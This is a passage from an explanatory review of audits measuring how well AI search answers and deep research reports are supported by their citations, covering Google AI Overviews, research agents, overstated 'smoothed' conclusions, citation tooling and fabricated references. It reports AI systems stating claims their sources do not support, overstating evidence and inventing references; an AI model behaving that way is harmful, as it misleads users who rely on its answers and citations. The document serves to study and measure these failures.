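| Sources disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film; one cited page says 2023 and another 2024. |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the cited page says it will only loop around it. |
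| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS; no cited page mentions AXS. |

The last three groups make up the 11.0 percent that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Omission is the most common of the three, which is hard to reconcile with Google's explanation that most Overview errors come from misread queries. A claim missing from the cited page may have come from the model's memory or from a Google database, and in either case the linked page is not its source.

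The smaller group of 1,367 claims on which Google's cited sources disagree matters more for contestability, because the Overview stated one version as fact. The two dates for the Marley museum are the same kind of case. Someone who reads only the Overview has no reason to suspect that the sources differ.

On average, 29.8 percent of the domains that Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, and only 31.5 percent were among the top five. Query fan-out probably explains much of this, because each extra search has its own first page. Google's statement that "top web results" back up its Overviews can therefore be true only of results that the user never sees. The missing domains were rated no lower than the others, averaging 0.757 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites, compared with 0.724 for cited domains that did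 appear on the first page.

Cited sites scored 0.732 overall, against 0.611 for everything on the first page. Much of that gap comes from the bottom of the page, where social media are common. The first ordinary result scored higher than the Overview's sources, at 0.777 against 0.740. The scale also covers only about 60 percent of the cited pages and half of the ordinary results. Oumi found that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites, but in the Washington data social and video platforms made up 14.2 percent of the citations and 49.9 percent of the links on the first page.

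Xu and colleagues report that the quality of the sources and the support for claims are largely independent. If that is right, Google cannot fix unsupported claims just by citing better sites, because the failure happens when the model turns pages into prose. The two may still be somewhat related, since Health had relatively credible sources (0.737) and the best-supported claims (94.8 percent), while Shopping had weaker sources (0.619) and 85.9 percent of its claims were supported, excluding one Overview about trending products. But these figures come from only 74 Health and 23 Shopping Overviews.

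### Why one audit found 33 percent and the other 11

The two teams' methods differed most in the text they checked claims against. Oumi used only the passages that the links pointed to, plus each page's title and address, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page. For example, an Overview might say that the fictional Ostrel Dam opened in 1987 and link to a passage about its height. If the year appeared three paragraphs further down, the claim would fail Oumi's test but pass Xu and colleagues' test. It would pass their test even if the year appeared only on a page cited for another sentence, and the median Overview cites eight pages. A user who follows a link and reads only the passage it leads to will therefore get results closer to Oumi's figure, since matching Xu and colleagues' figure would require reading everything cited.

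Neither figure is citation precision as Liu and colleagues defined it, since neither team asked whether each link supports the particular statement beside it.

The teams also counted in different units. Webb describes checking each sentence. Oumi's totals work out to three claims per answer, and the Washington totals to 13. Answers to trivia questions are probably shorter, which would explain some of the gap. But splitting answers into larger units would also raise Oumi's rate of unsupported claims, because a long unit fails if any part of it does.

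The audits also used different kinds of questions. OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions partly because models got them wrong, and many concern facts that few pages mention. The Washington queries came from trending topics, which have fresh news coverage. Half were about sport, and a page that reports a match usually contains the score. One would expect the same system to support its answers better on such topics.

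Both teams relied on an LLM judge, but their evidence for its reliability differs. Oumi had a person check HallOumi++ on 25 accurate Overviews, a very small sample, and reports no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. Webb names the judge of correctness as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. HallOumi++ also has labels such as "inferred" and "common knowledge", and Webb does not say which of them count as unsupported. Oumi also has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for building such models and advertises them in the post.

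Xu and colleagues had two people label 100 claims, 20 from each group, and the model's labels matched their final verdicts on 98. Both of the model's errors favored the Overview. The labelers included the paper's first author.

The Washington rate also depends on a few choices. Counting vague support as no support would raise it to 15.4 percent. The researchers also did not download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so a claim that rested on one of these could look unsupported. The rate would fall to about 5.3 percent under the very generous assumption that these pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them. Weather questions caused further false alarms, because Google appears to take temperatures from a live feed, and the cited page had changed by the time the researchers read it. The researchers treat these cases as an artefact of measurement,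 but they are a real, if mild, defect in provenance, since the Overview links to a page that was not the source of the number.

Finally, Oumi left out far more answers than Xu and colleagues, who dropped only 92 of 7,583. Oumi assessed only Overviews whose links all led to a passage it could find, so its 1,609 answers are 37 percent of the 4,326 searches. Nobody knows whether the excluded answers were better or worse.

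No way of analyzing the Washington data brings its rate close to 33 percent. Differences in the passages, units and questions must account for most of the gap, but nobody has run both methods on the same Overviews, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### From claims to whole answers

A rate of 11 percent per claim sounds low until one asks how many answers are free of unsupported claims. If each claim fails with probability *u*, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim with this probability:

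1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ

With *u* = 0.11 and *n* = 13, this gives 1 − 0.89¹³, or 78 percent. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9 percent of the Overviews had support for every claim, so the actual share with at least one unsupported claim was lower, at 58.1 percent.

Part of the difference comes from variation in length. Overviews in the study had between zero and 64 claims, and short ones often have no faulty claims. If half of all Overviews had five claims and half had 21, the average would still be 13, but the formula would give 68 percent.

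The rest comes from errors that occur together, which breaks the assumption of independence. One unread page can remove the support for every claim that depended on it. The temperature, wind and chance of rain in a weather summary will all be out of date an hour later. If the model has misunderstood the question, most of its answer may be wrong. The 10,816 unsupported claims were clustered in 4,350 Overviews, about 2.5 in each, whereas independent errors would have put about 1.9 in each faulty answer. In 205 Overviews, fewer than half the claims had support, and in 64 none did.

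The same calculation for Oumi, with three claims per answer and a third of them unsupported, predicts that 70 percent of answers would have a flaw. The measured share is between 52 and 61 percent, depending on how many incorrect answers also contained an unsupported claim.

The two audits' rates of unsupported claims differ by a factor of three, but their rates of answers with at least one unsupported claim are nearly the same. This is partly a coincidence, since the Washington answers had four times as many claims that could fail. By either method, more than half of the Overviews in early 2026 contained something that the cited material did not support, though often it was a detail. The median Overview in the Washington study had support for 93 percent of its claims, or 14 out of 15. The 58 percent may be somewhat low, because the model that extracted the claims missed about one fact in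 six, or somewhat high, because nobody read the social media pages.

### Google's reply to Oumi

Google told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes". In the longer statement that Ortiz quotes, a spokesperson objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark known to contain errors, with questions unlike those people ask Google. Google prefers its own cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, which has about a quarter of the questions.

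Errors in the benchmark could affect the 91 percent figure, because a wrong answer key can make a correct Overview look incorrect. The 67 percent figure does not depend on the answer key, because HallOumi++ compared claims with the cited passages. Webb adds that Gemini models' scores on the two versions of the benchmark are within about three points of each other.

The objection to using AI to grade AI is fair, and it applies to nearly all large audits, including the Washington one. Webb replies that Google uses the same method. A measured error rate for the AI grader would be a stronger defence, but 25 Overviews are too few to establish one.

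Google has a better case on the choice of questions. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid", but defended the need for outside tests. The *Times* had applied the 9 percent error rate to Google's five trillion searches a year to get "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is 51 million. But most searches may not produce an Overview. Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of the trending queries in the Washington study and 51.5 percent of a sample of ordinary searches in Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. These rates would reduce the total to about 7 million or 26 million an hour, and ordinary questions are probably easier than SimpleQA's.

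This objection applies only partly to the Washington study, because people really had made its searches. But they were trending queries, which include a lot of sport and few of the obscure or personal questions that many people ask. Google could resolve this by publishing figures from its own logs. It did publish one result for comparison, from its own test, in which Gemini 3 without search got 28 percent of answers wrong. The company says that Overviews do better. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, pointed out to Ortiz in July that Google had not released independently verified accuracy data for Overviews.

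Google has since documented its methods in more detail. Its *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* describes how it chooses pages to link to, how it checks responses and links, and what publishers can do about incorrect attribution. The British regulator had ordered Google to explain similar subjects. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on the document on 24 November, nine days before the British deadline.

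Google has also changed the product since both teams finished collecting data, so the rates above describe the Overviews of early 2026. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced new ways of showing links in Overviews on 6 May, and Google launched Gemini 3.5 the same month.

### Debates, politicians and breaking news

In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues sent the same 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model with search switched on. For the average query, ordinary search and the Overview shared only 18 percent of the sources that either returned. Overviews and Gemini shared 11 percent.

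Some of this follows from publishers' decisions. Twenty-one well-known publishers, among them the BBC, CNN, Reuters and *The New York Times*, never appeared among Gemini's sources. All had opted their pages out of Gemini through a control called Google-Extended. The control does not apply to Overviews, yet Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that used it. The researchers could not explain why. A publisher that opts out of one product may therefore be cited less in another.

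The researchers then looked at queries where errors could do public harm. They used 1,000 debate questions, such as whether immigration laws should be reformed, and asked what each current member of the US Congress and each runner-up in the last election was known for. They also used 863 topics trending on Google.

On the debate questions, 33.4 percent of Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6 percent of Gemini's answers. The measure covers only the opening, so the other side may have appeared further down, but a reader who stopped after the first line of one of these answers would get a verdict. The result is still notable because Google says that AI Mode, its more conversational search feature, should avoid appearing to take a position on disputed topics.

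Overviews appeared for 93.8 percent of queries about the politicians, although Google says it tries to prevent them on highly sensitive topics. In the Washington data, they appeared for only 7.5 percent of trending political queries. This is probably largely because Grossman and colleagues asked full questions, while most trending queries are a few words long. Overviews cited official sites such as congress.gov less often than ordinary search did, and news organisations more often. Gemini relied more on Fandom, a host of fan-written wikis, and on Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from xAI.

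The paper raises concerns about credibility, but the gap it reports is small. Sites rated medium or low by Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news outlets, made up 10.6 percent of the rated sources in ordinary search, 11.4 percent in Overviews and 15.0 percent in Gemini. About half of the sources had no rating.

Overviews were rare for trending topics, at 8.1 percent, and rarer still in a topic's first five days, which fits Google's stated caution about breaking news. Those that did appear could be badly wrong. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, which made the claim look well supported, but the claim appeared in only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

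Overviews are also hard to retrace because their sources change. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment and scored how similar the two ranked lists of sources were, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Ordinary search scored 0.86 and Overviews 0.69. After a trivial edit, such as "what's" for "what is", the scores fell to 0.74 for ordinary search and 0.49 for Overviews. The sources changed more over longer periods. When Xu and colleagues compared Overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.24 percent of the pairs cited exactly the same pages. Google's advice to ask a question in several ways will turn up more sources, but a user who wants to check a claim from an earlier Overview may not find the pages it cited.

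## Deep research reports: working links to pages that do not support the claim

Deep research agents, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, run many searches and write a long report with citations. One report can cite dozens of pages, so few readers will open more than a handful. In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and four colleagues, all at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, used software to open every cited page.

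### From a report to pairs of claim and citation

Onweller and colleagues gave each model web search and a prompt that set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. The model wrote its report in Markdown, and a program that used no language model processed it. The program cleaned up the spacing and deleted code blocks, whose brackets can look like citations. It collected citations in several notations, including numbered references, footnotes and embedded links, and merged duplicates. It then split the text into sentences and matched each one with its citations.

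Many reports put one link at the end of a passage, so the program applies that link to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a report on the invented Ostrel Dam reads, "The dam opened in 1987. It supplies three towns. It has cut flood damage by 40 percent," with a link after the last sentence. The program pairs each of the three sentences with the linked page.

Software then fetched every cited page, and each pair went through three pass-or-fail tests:

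- **Link works.** The address returns readable content. Missing pages, paywalls, blocked access and timeouts all fail. Some dead addresses never existed, but this test does not separate those from pages that have moved.
- **Relevant content.** An LLM judge decides whether the page is about the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact check.** An LLM judge decides whether the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. The claim fails if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain.

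Despite its name, the fact check measures whether the page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Link works | On topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
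| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 17% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 30% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
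| OSS-120B (open) | 40% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic. The share of claims that the cited pages supported was lower, ranging from 39 to 77 percent with a median of 54. GPT-5.4 had almost no dead links and 94 percent of its cited pages were relevant, but they supported fewer than half of its claims. A reader who only checks that a few links open and look relevant will therefore learn very little about whether the claims hold.

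Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, although Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's models always produced a cited report and included the most citations. Anthropic's models sometimes failed to produce a cited report but had the two highest support rates. Onweller and colleagues suggest that citing selectively works better than citing exhaustively. That is plausible, but the companies' models differ in many other ways.

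### How far to trust the percentages

Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but every success rate in their table is a multiple of one-thirtieth. For example, 83.3 percent is 25 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives it. Each model therefore probably answered about 30 questions. If so, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports, and gaps of a few points between models mean little.

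The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. The paper states no such limit for the support judge, though its pseudocode passes the same page text to both. If the support judge had the same limit, a claim taken from the middle of a long document would be marked unsupported even if the citation was good.

Treating an omission as a failure is right for provenance, because a reader who follows the link does not find the claim, but it groups misplaced links with inventions. The judge's instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, separate contradicted, partly supported and insufficiently documented claims, and do not count a failed download as a contradiction. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked claims against everything an agent had retrieved. A substantial fraction were supported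 by a page that the answer cited elsewhere, and others by search results that the answer never cited. ChatGPT's claims in these groups scored almost as high for factuality as its correctly cited ones.

The rule for uncited sentences also produces failures, since a link at the end of a paragraph may have been meant only for the last sentence. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark, instead uses a model to match each uncited sentence to an earlier citation by meaning. Onweller and colleagues also judge each pair of sentence and page separately, so a sentence supported only by two pages together could fail twice.

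The judge's accuracy is also unknown, because the team reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but reports no error rate. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic judges on the same answers and got rates of unsupported citations from about 3 to about 18 percent. In a test against human labels, GPT-4o accepted only 46 percent of the supported claims and rejected 92 percent of the unsupported ones. Under such a judge, a report with flawless citations would score 46 percent. Nine of the eleven commercial models scored higher than that, so the judge in *Cited but Not Verified* was evidently more lenient, by an unknown amount.

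People also fail strict checks of this kind. While preparing *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), its author required every quantitative claim in a first draft to match a verbatim quotation from its source. Five of fifteen claims failed, one because the source contradicted it and four because they were broader than the evidence. Fifteen claims is a small sample, but deep research reports clearly should not be measured against a score of 100 percent.

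Most of these choices lower the measured rate, so the true support rates are probably somewhat above 39 to 77 percent. But they are unlikely to be high, because a study with a different method also found poor support. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined the three top-ranked open-source research agents on 20 questions. They took the source pages from each agent's own log, which avoids dead links and paywalls, and matched citations to sentences by meaning. Citations supported 59 percent of the sentences that needed them in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28 percent in MS-Agent and 7 percent in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. The DeepTRACE audit also found many statements in research reports that the listed sources did not support.

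### Why support fell as agents searched more

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions, that two models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports claim | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
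| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that must combine more passages confuses facts or attaches them to the wrong source.

Judging by the percentages, some rows may rest on very few claims. A score of 78.6 percent could come from as few as 14 claims, 11 of them supported, and 80.0 percent from as few as five. Claude's three scores at 50 calls are consistent with 49 claims, while GPT-5.4's scores at 150 calls require at least 120. If GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6 percent is based on only 14 claims, the true rate there could be anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent. Even so, its drop to 17 percent is too large to be chance. Claude's decline is less certain, though its scores fall at almost every step.

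The depth experiment may also rest on few or unusual questions. In the main benchmark, where the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent, better than in the depth experiment at any setting above two calls.

Even if the decline is real, other things change with the amount of text. An agent with two calls can make only a few claims, probably ones that the top results state outright. With 150 calls it makes many more, and more of them draw on several pages, which lowers their scores on the pair-by-pair test. A longer list of sources also gives the model more chances to attach the wrong link to a true statement.

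Research agents may also read too little of each page rather than too much in total. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked which cited pages two newer models had opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. The paper also found that systems citing more documents overstated their conclusions more, but this relationship nearly disappeared among reports by the same system. If volume were the cause, the relationship should have held within each system too.

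In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied how much of each retrieved source a model small enough for a laptop received. The share of supported claims rose from 45 to 58 percent when the model received the first 1,500 characters of each source instead of the first 400. A second automatic judge confirmed the rise. Larger models and longer inputs may behave differently.

Hirsch and colleagues provide the best evidence for something like overload. They traced errors to the component that introduced them. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of cases. In AI-Q, 62 percent of sentences in the summaries of full search results contained mistakes, as did 71 percent of sentences in the research notes. The problem therefore seems to start when a model merges several documents. In the final reports of AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors arose in the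 last stage and concerned citations, such as a missing link or a link that covered only part of the sentence. About 31 percent of AI-Q's errors were fabrications.

Merging sources and losing track of the links between them explains the known results better than the volume of text does. Deeper searching gives a model more sources to merge. To settle this, researchers would have to keep the questions and useful pages fixed and add only irrelevant pages.

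### Newer models and overstated conclusions

Singha Roy and colleagues' October 2026 study covers models released after those in Onweller's table. It measures a subtler failure they call smoothing, in which a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. In the dam example, a report might conclude that the dam "has sharply reduced flooding" and cite the company's estimate of 40 percent, while one of the report's other sources contains the hydrologists' 15 percent. The claim would pass a support test against the company's page.

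To find such cases, a model extracts each report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The software groups the evidence by topic, and an LLM judge scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading.

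On one set of research questions, with about 65 reports per system, 27 percent of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol reached that level, compared with 29 percent for Luna, 52 for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 for Gemini Deep Research. A human who scored the same claims agreed on only 62 percent of those the judge had rated 3 or above. The true shares are therefore probably lower, but the gap between Gemini and the GPT models is too wide to be explained by this disagreement.

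The team then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match their wording to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone had nearly as large an effect. The new reports were 30 to 40 percent longer. The models also had to process about 117,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models process text) of cited documents per Luna report and 324,000 per Sonnet 5 report.

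No one has published a rerun of Onweller's test on these models, so it is unknown whether the basic support rate has improved. Smoothing results cannot show whether it has, because a conclusion can have support and still be overstated.

### Citations that point to an exact passage

One engineering reply is to cite the sentences that support a claim instead of a whole page. Anthropic offers this to developers, and Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation, describes the process:

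1. The developer supplies documents and switches citations on.
2. The system splits the documents into sentences. Developers can also supply their own blocks of text.
3. Claude writes its answer in segments and attaches to each a compact pointer to the sentences it relies on.
4. Software turns each pointer into the quoted text and a location, such as a range of characters or a page number in a PDF.

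The software copies the quotation from the document, so the model cannot invent it. But the model chooses the passage, and no step checks that the passage supports the claim. Anthropic also warns that the system does not guarantee a citation for every item.

In the dam example, a reader would see "As of 2019" and "about 40 percent" next to an answer that had left out both. The "disputed" tag would still be missing, because the text extractor removed it before the model saw the article. A developer can give Claude the author and date as background, but Claude cannot cite that background, so it is up to the developer to show it to the reader.

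The feature is cheap, since it adds only a little to the input and the quoted text is not charged as output. Evidence of its benefits comes mainly from the seller. Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature beat most developers' own methods and raised recall by up to 15 percent. Endex, a customer that builds financial research tools, said that errors in sources and formatting fell from 10 percent to zero. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted at the January launch that developers would have to do quite a bit of work to get value from it.

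Independent tests show that finding the right passage is much harder than finding the right document. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from 0 to 100 for two small open models on both tasks. When simply asked for quotations on a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 34 for documents and 13 for passages. Restricting the model, word by word, to text that occurs in the document raised the passage score to 55. Letting it write freely instead, then replacing each near-quotation with the closest real passage, raised the score to 62. On biomedical and expert questions, the same model stayed below 30 with every method. In the biomedical set, 82 percent of citations pointed to the first two of the five documents supplied, so the order of the sources influenced what the models cited.

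Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, had four open models cite units of 1 to 32 sentences and compared only citations that covered the same total amount of text. Citation quality was lowest for single sentences and usually peaked at four to eight. Requiring single sentences meant forgoing a median gain of 40 percent in citation quality, while the correctness of the answers barely changed. A single sentence often lacks the context needed to understand it, such as the name that "he" refers to. Designers who want both accuracy and quick checking could cite the paragraph and highlight the key sentence.

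### Checking each claim after writing

The other response is to check the citations after the text is written. In the method Goo and colleagues describe, a small judge model compares each claim with its cited passage. If the passage does not support the claim, the software ranks the other retrieved passages by the words they share with the claim and has the judge check the best one. If that passage fails too, the software leaves the claim in place and flags it for the reader.

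Because the judge makes mistakes, the team sets its threshold using citations that humans have already marked as unsupported. Let *n* be the number of these, and α the share of bad citations that the developer is willing to miss. Sort their scores from lowest to highest and take the one in this position, rounded up:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

With 99 known bad citations and a tolerance of 10 percent, *k* is 90, so the system flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest score among those 99. It then has at least a 90 percent chance of catching a new bad citation, provided that the citation resembles the ones used to set the threshold. The guarantee covers only bad citations, and a strict threshold will also flag many sound ones that someone has to review.

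Repairs can raise the support rate by shrinking the report. Chaganti tried three repairs on short drafts by the laptop model. Deleting unsupported claims raised the share of supported claims from 44 to 69 percent, rewriting them raised it to 66, and moving their citations raised it to 67. But the repaired drafts cited 27 to 30 percent of the papers a good answer should have used, down from 39 percent. A score that multiplies the two measures rose only from 0.17 to between 0.18 and 0.20. The repairs make a report less misleading, but they don't add the sources the agent missed.

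Checks during the research can do more, but they require the agent to process more text. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), an agent that verified its intermediate findings and searched again when a check failed answered 73 percent of 150 difficult questions correctly, compared with 57 percent without the checks. The checks raised the median amount of text it processed per question from 453,000 to 1,042,000 tokens.

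Some simpler fixes also help. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) corrected citations after the answer was written and improved an Amazon system's overall accuracy score by 15 percent in relative terms, with little delay. When Hirsch and colleagues added a sentence to AI-Q's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation, citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent. Replacing the agent's research notes with extracts from the pages gave the same gain and raised precision from 88 to 94 percent. Both recall gains are small compared with the statistical uncertainty of about four points on each figure. However, Saxena and colleagues found that adding citations afterwards was 39 percent slower than citing while writing, for the retrieval-based method on one dataset.

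A second pass also depends on the quality of its checker. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. An LLM checker approved almost all the numbers that came from the cited source, but it also approved 19 of the 53 that could not be traced to theirs. A program that matched exact words and digits made fewer false approvals but approved only about a third of the traceable numbers. When both judged a number traceable, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. Developers could therefore accept the numbers both approve and send the rest to a person.

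None of these checks can detect whether the cited page is itself wrong or out of date. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests a defence in which a model with web search tries to corroborate the central claim of each retrieved document and labels the document real or fabricated. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked claims in research reports against the wider scientific literature. They planted claims with known answers among those they gave to doctoral-level specialists, who judged only 60.8 percent of the planted claims correctly, even in their own fields. The team then let a checking agent challenge a label by submitting evidence, and a specialist decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the planted claims had risen to 90.9 percent. The published benchmark includes the reasoning behind every label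 so that others can dispute it.

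## References to works that do not exist

Deep research agents usually link to pages that exist, even when those pages do not support the claims. A model that writes references without searching composes the author, title, journal and year from what it learned in training, so the reference may describe a work that does not exist.

Reports on "hallucinated citations" often count this failure together with two others. Suppose that the two hydrologists who dispute the figure for the fictional Ostrel Dam have published their estimate of 15 percent in a journal:

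| Failure | Example | What a reader who looks it up finds |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | An answer cites an article on the dam that nobody wrote. | Nothing |
| Wrong details | An answer cites the hydrologists' article with the wrong year and another paper's DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication. | The article, after some searching |
| Unsupported claim | An answer cites the hydrologists' article correctly, but for a reduction of 40 percent. | An article that says 15 percent |

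A fabricated reference has no author to question and no journal that could publish a correction. A reference with wrong details wastes the reader's time and may credit the wrong person, but the claim still has a source. A database search can expose a fabricated reference, and checking each field can expose wrong details, but someone has to read the work to find out whether it supports the claim.

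References to real works tend to contain different errors from fabricated references. According to the survey of earlier studies in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models that cite a real work usually get the title right, and the DOI is the field they most often get wrong. Fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, always had errors in several fields.

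### An audit of ten models without search

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models from six developers for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no web search. Naser used one prompt to ask for the most important papers on a topic and another to ask for recent advances, and ran each three times. With a third kind of prompt, the models only had to choose five papers from a list.

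A program then looked for each of the 69,557 resulting citations in three scholarly databases and scored the best match out of 100:

Score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each of the three measures runs from 0 to 1. Naser's main analysis counts every citation that scores below 80 as hallucinated, and a second analysis lowers the threshold to 65:

| Model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
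|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The higher threshold groups fabricated references with references that have wrong details. A citation with the right authors and year but a title similarity of one half scores 70, although the work may well exist. To test the scoring, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for a sample of the citations. It found that 71 of the 75 citations scored between 65 and 79 were real, as were 8 of the 75 that the program had classed as hallucinated. If those proportions hold across all the citations, about 17 percent were to works that do not exist, compared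 with the 42 percent that the main threshold gives. This is a rough estimate, because the sample was small and a language model did the checking, but the evidence favours the lower column.

The choice of threshold also changes the apparent progress between generations. GPT-5-mini beat GPT-4o-mini by 34 points at the higher threshold but by only 7 at the lower one, so most of the gain was probably in getting the details right. Claude Haiku got worse between versions at both thresholds. These rates don't describe today's leading models, because Naser tested mid-tier and smaller models rather than the largest systems of the time.

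Every model did worse when asked for recent papers. At the higher threshold, the rates were 74.1 percent for recent work and 55.0 percent for foundational work. Both are above the overall 42 percent, perhaps because that figure includes prompts where models chose from a list. Naser attributes the gap to training data, since older, famous works appear in many training documents, while a recent paper may appear in few or none. The differences between fields fit this explanation. Rates were lowest in AI research (26.6 percent), much of which is free online, and highest in structural engineering (50.1 percent), where most journals require a subscription.

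As a control, Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics but told them not to cite specific papers. None of the 3,030 answers contained a citation, and Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication. But the result shows only that the models follow an instruction not to cite, not what they would do with an ordinary question, which neither requests nor forbids citations.

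Comparing models is an easy way to filter out fabrications. The program found a real work matching 16.5 percent of the titles that only one model gave, 87.4 percent of those that two models gave, and 95.6 percent of those that three or more gave. Repeating a prompt also helps. The program matched 28.6 percent of the titles that a model gave in only one of three runs and 88.9 percent of those that a model gave in at least two. An invented title tends to change from run to run, while a real one recurs because it appeared often in the model's training data.

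The same mechanism limits the filter. The real works that the models cited had a median of several hundred to more than a thousand citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. A researcher who keeps only the titles that three models agree on will therefore lose many real but obscure papers, perhaps including those that dispute a well-known result. The models are not fully independent, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared more than half of their combined titles. Agreement also shows only that a work exists, not that it supports the claim.

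### Where "11 to 57 percent" comes from

Later work repeats Naser's range without its conditions. In the PricewaterhouseCoopers study of deep research reports, Onweller and colleagues write twice that hallucination rates run from 11 to 57 percent across commercially deployed models, and they credit the figure to *CiteAudit*, a paper they attribute to Yuan and others. The range matches Naser's 11.4 to 56.8 percent, and the wording matches the description of Naser's ten models. *CiteAudit* is about how well software detects bad references, and its main results contain no rate at which models invent them. Its current version is by Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) and lists no Yuan as an author.

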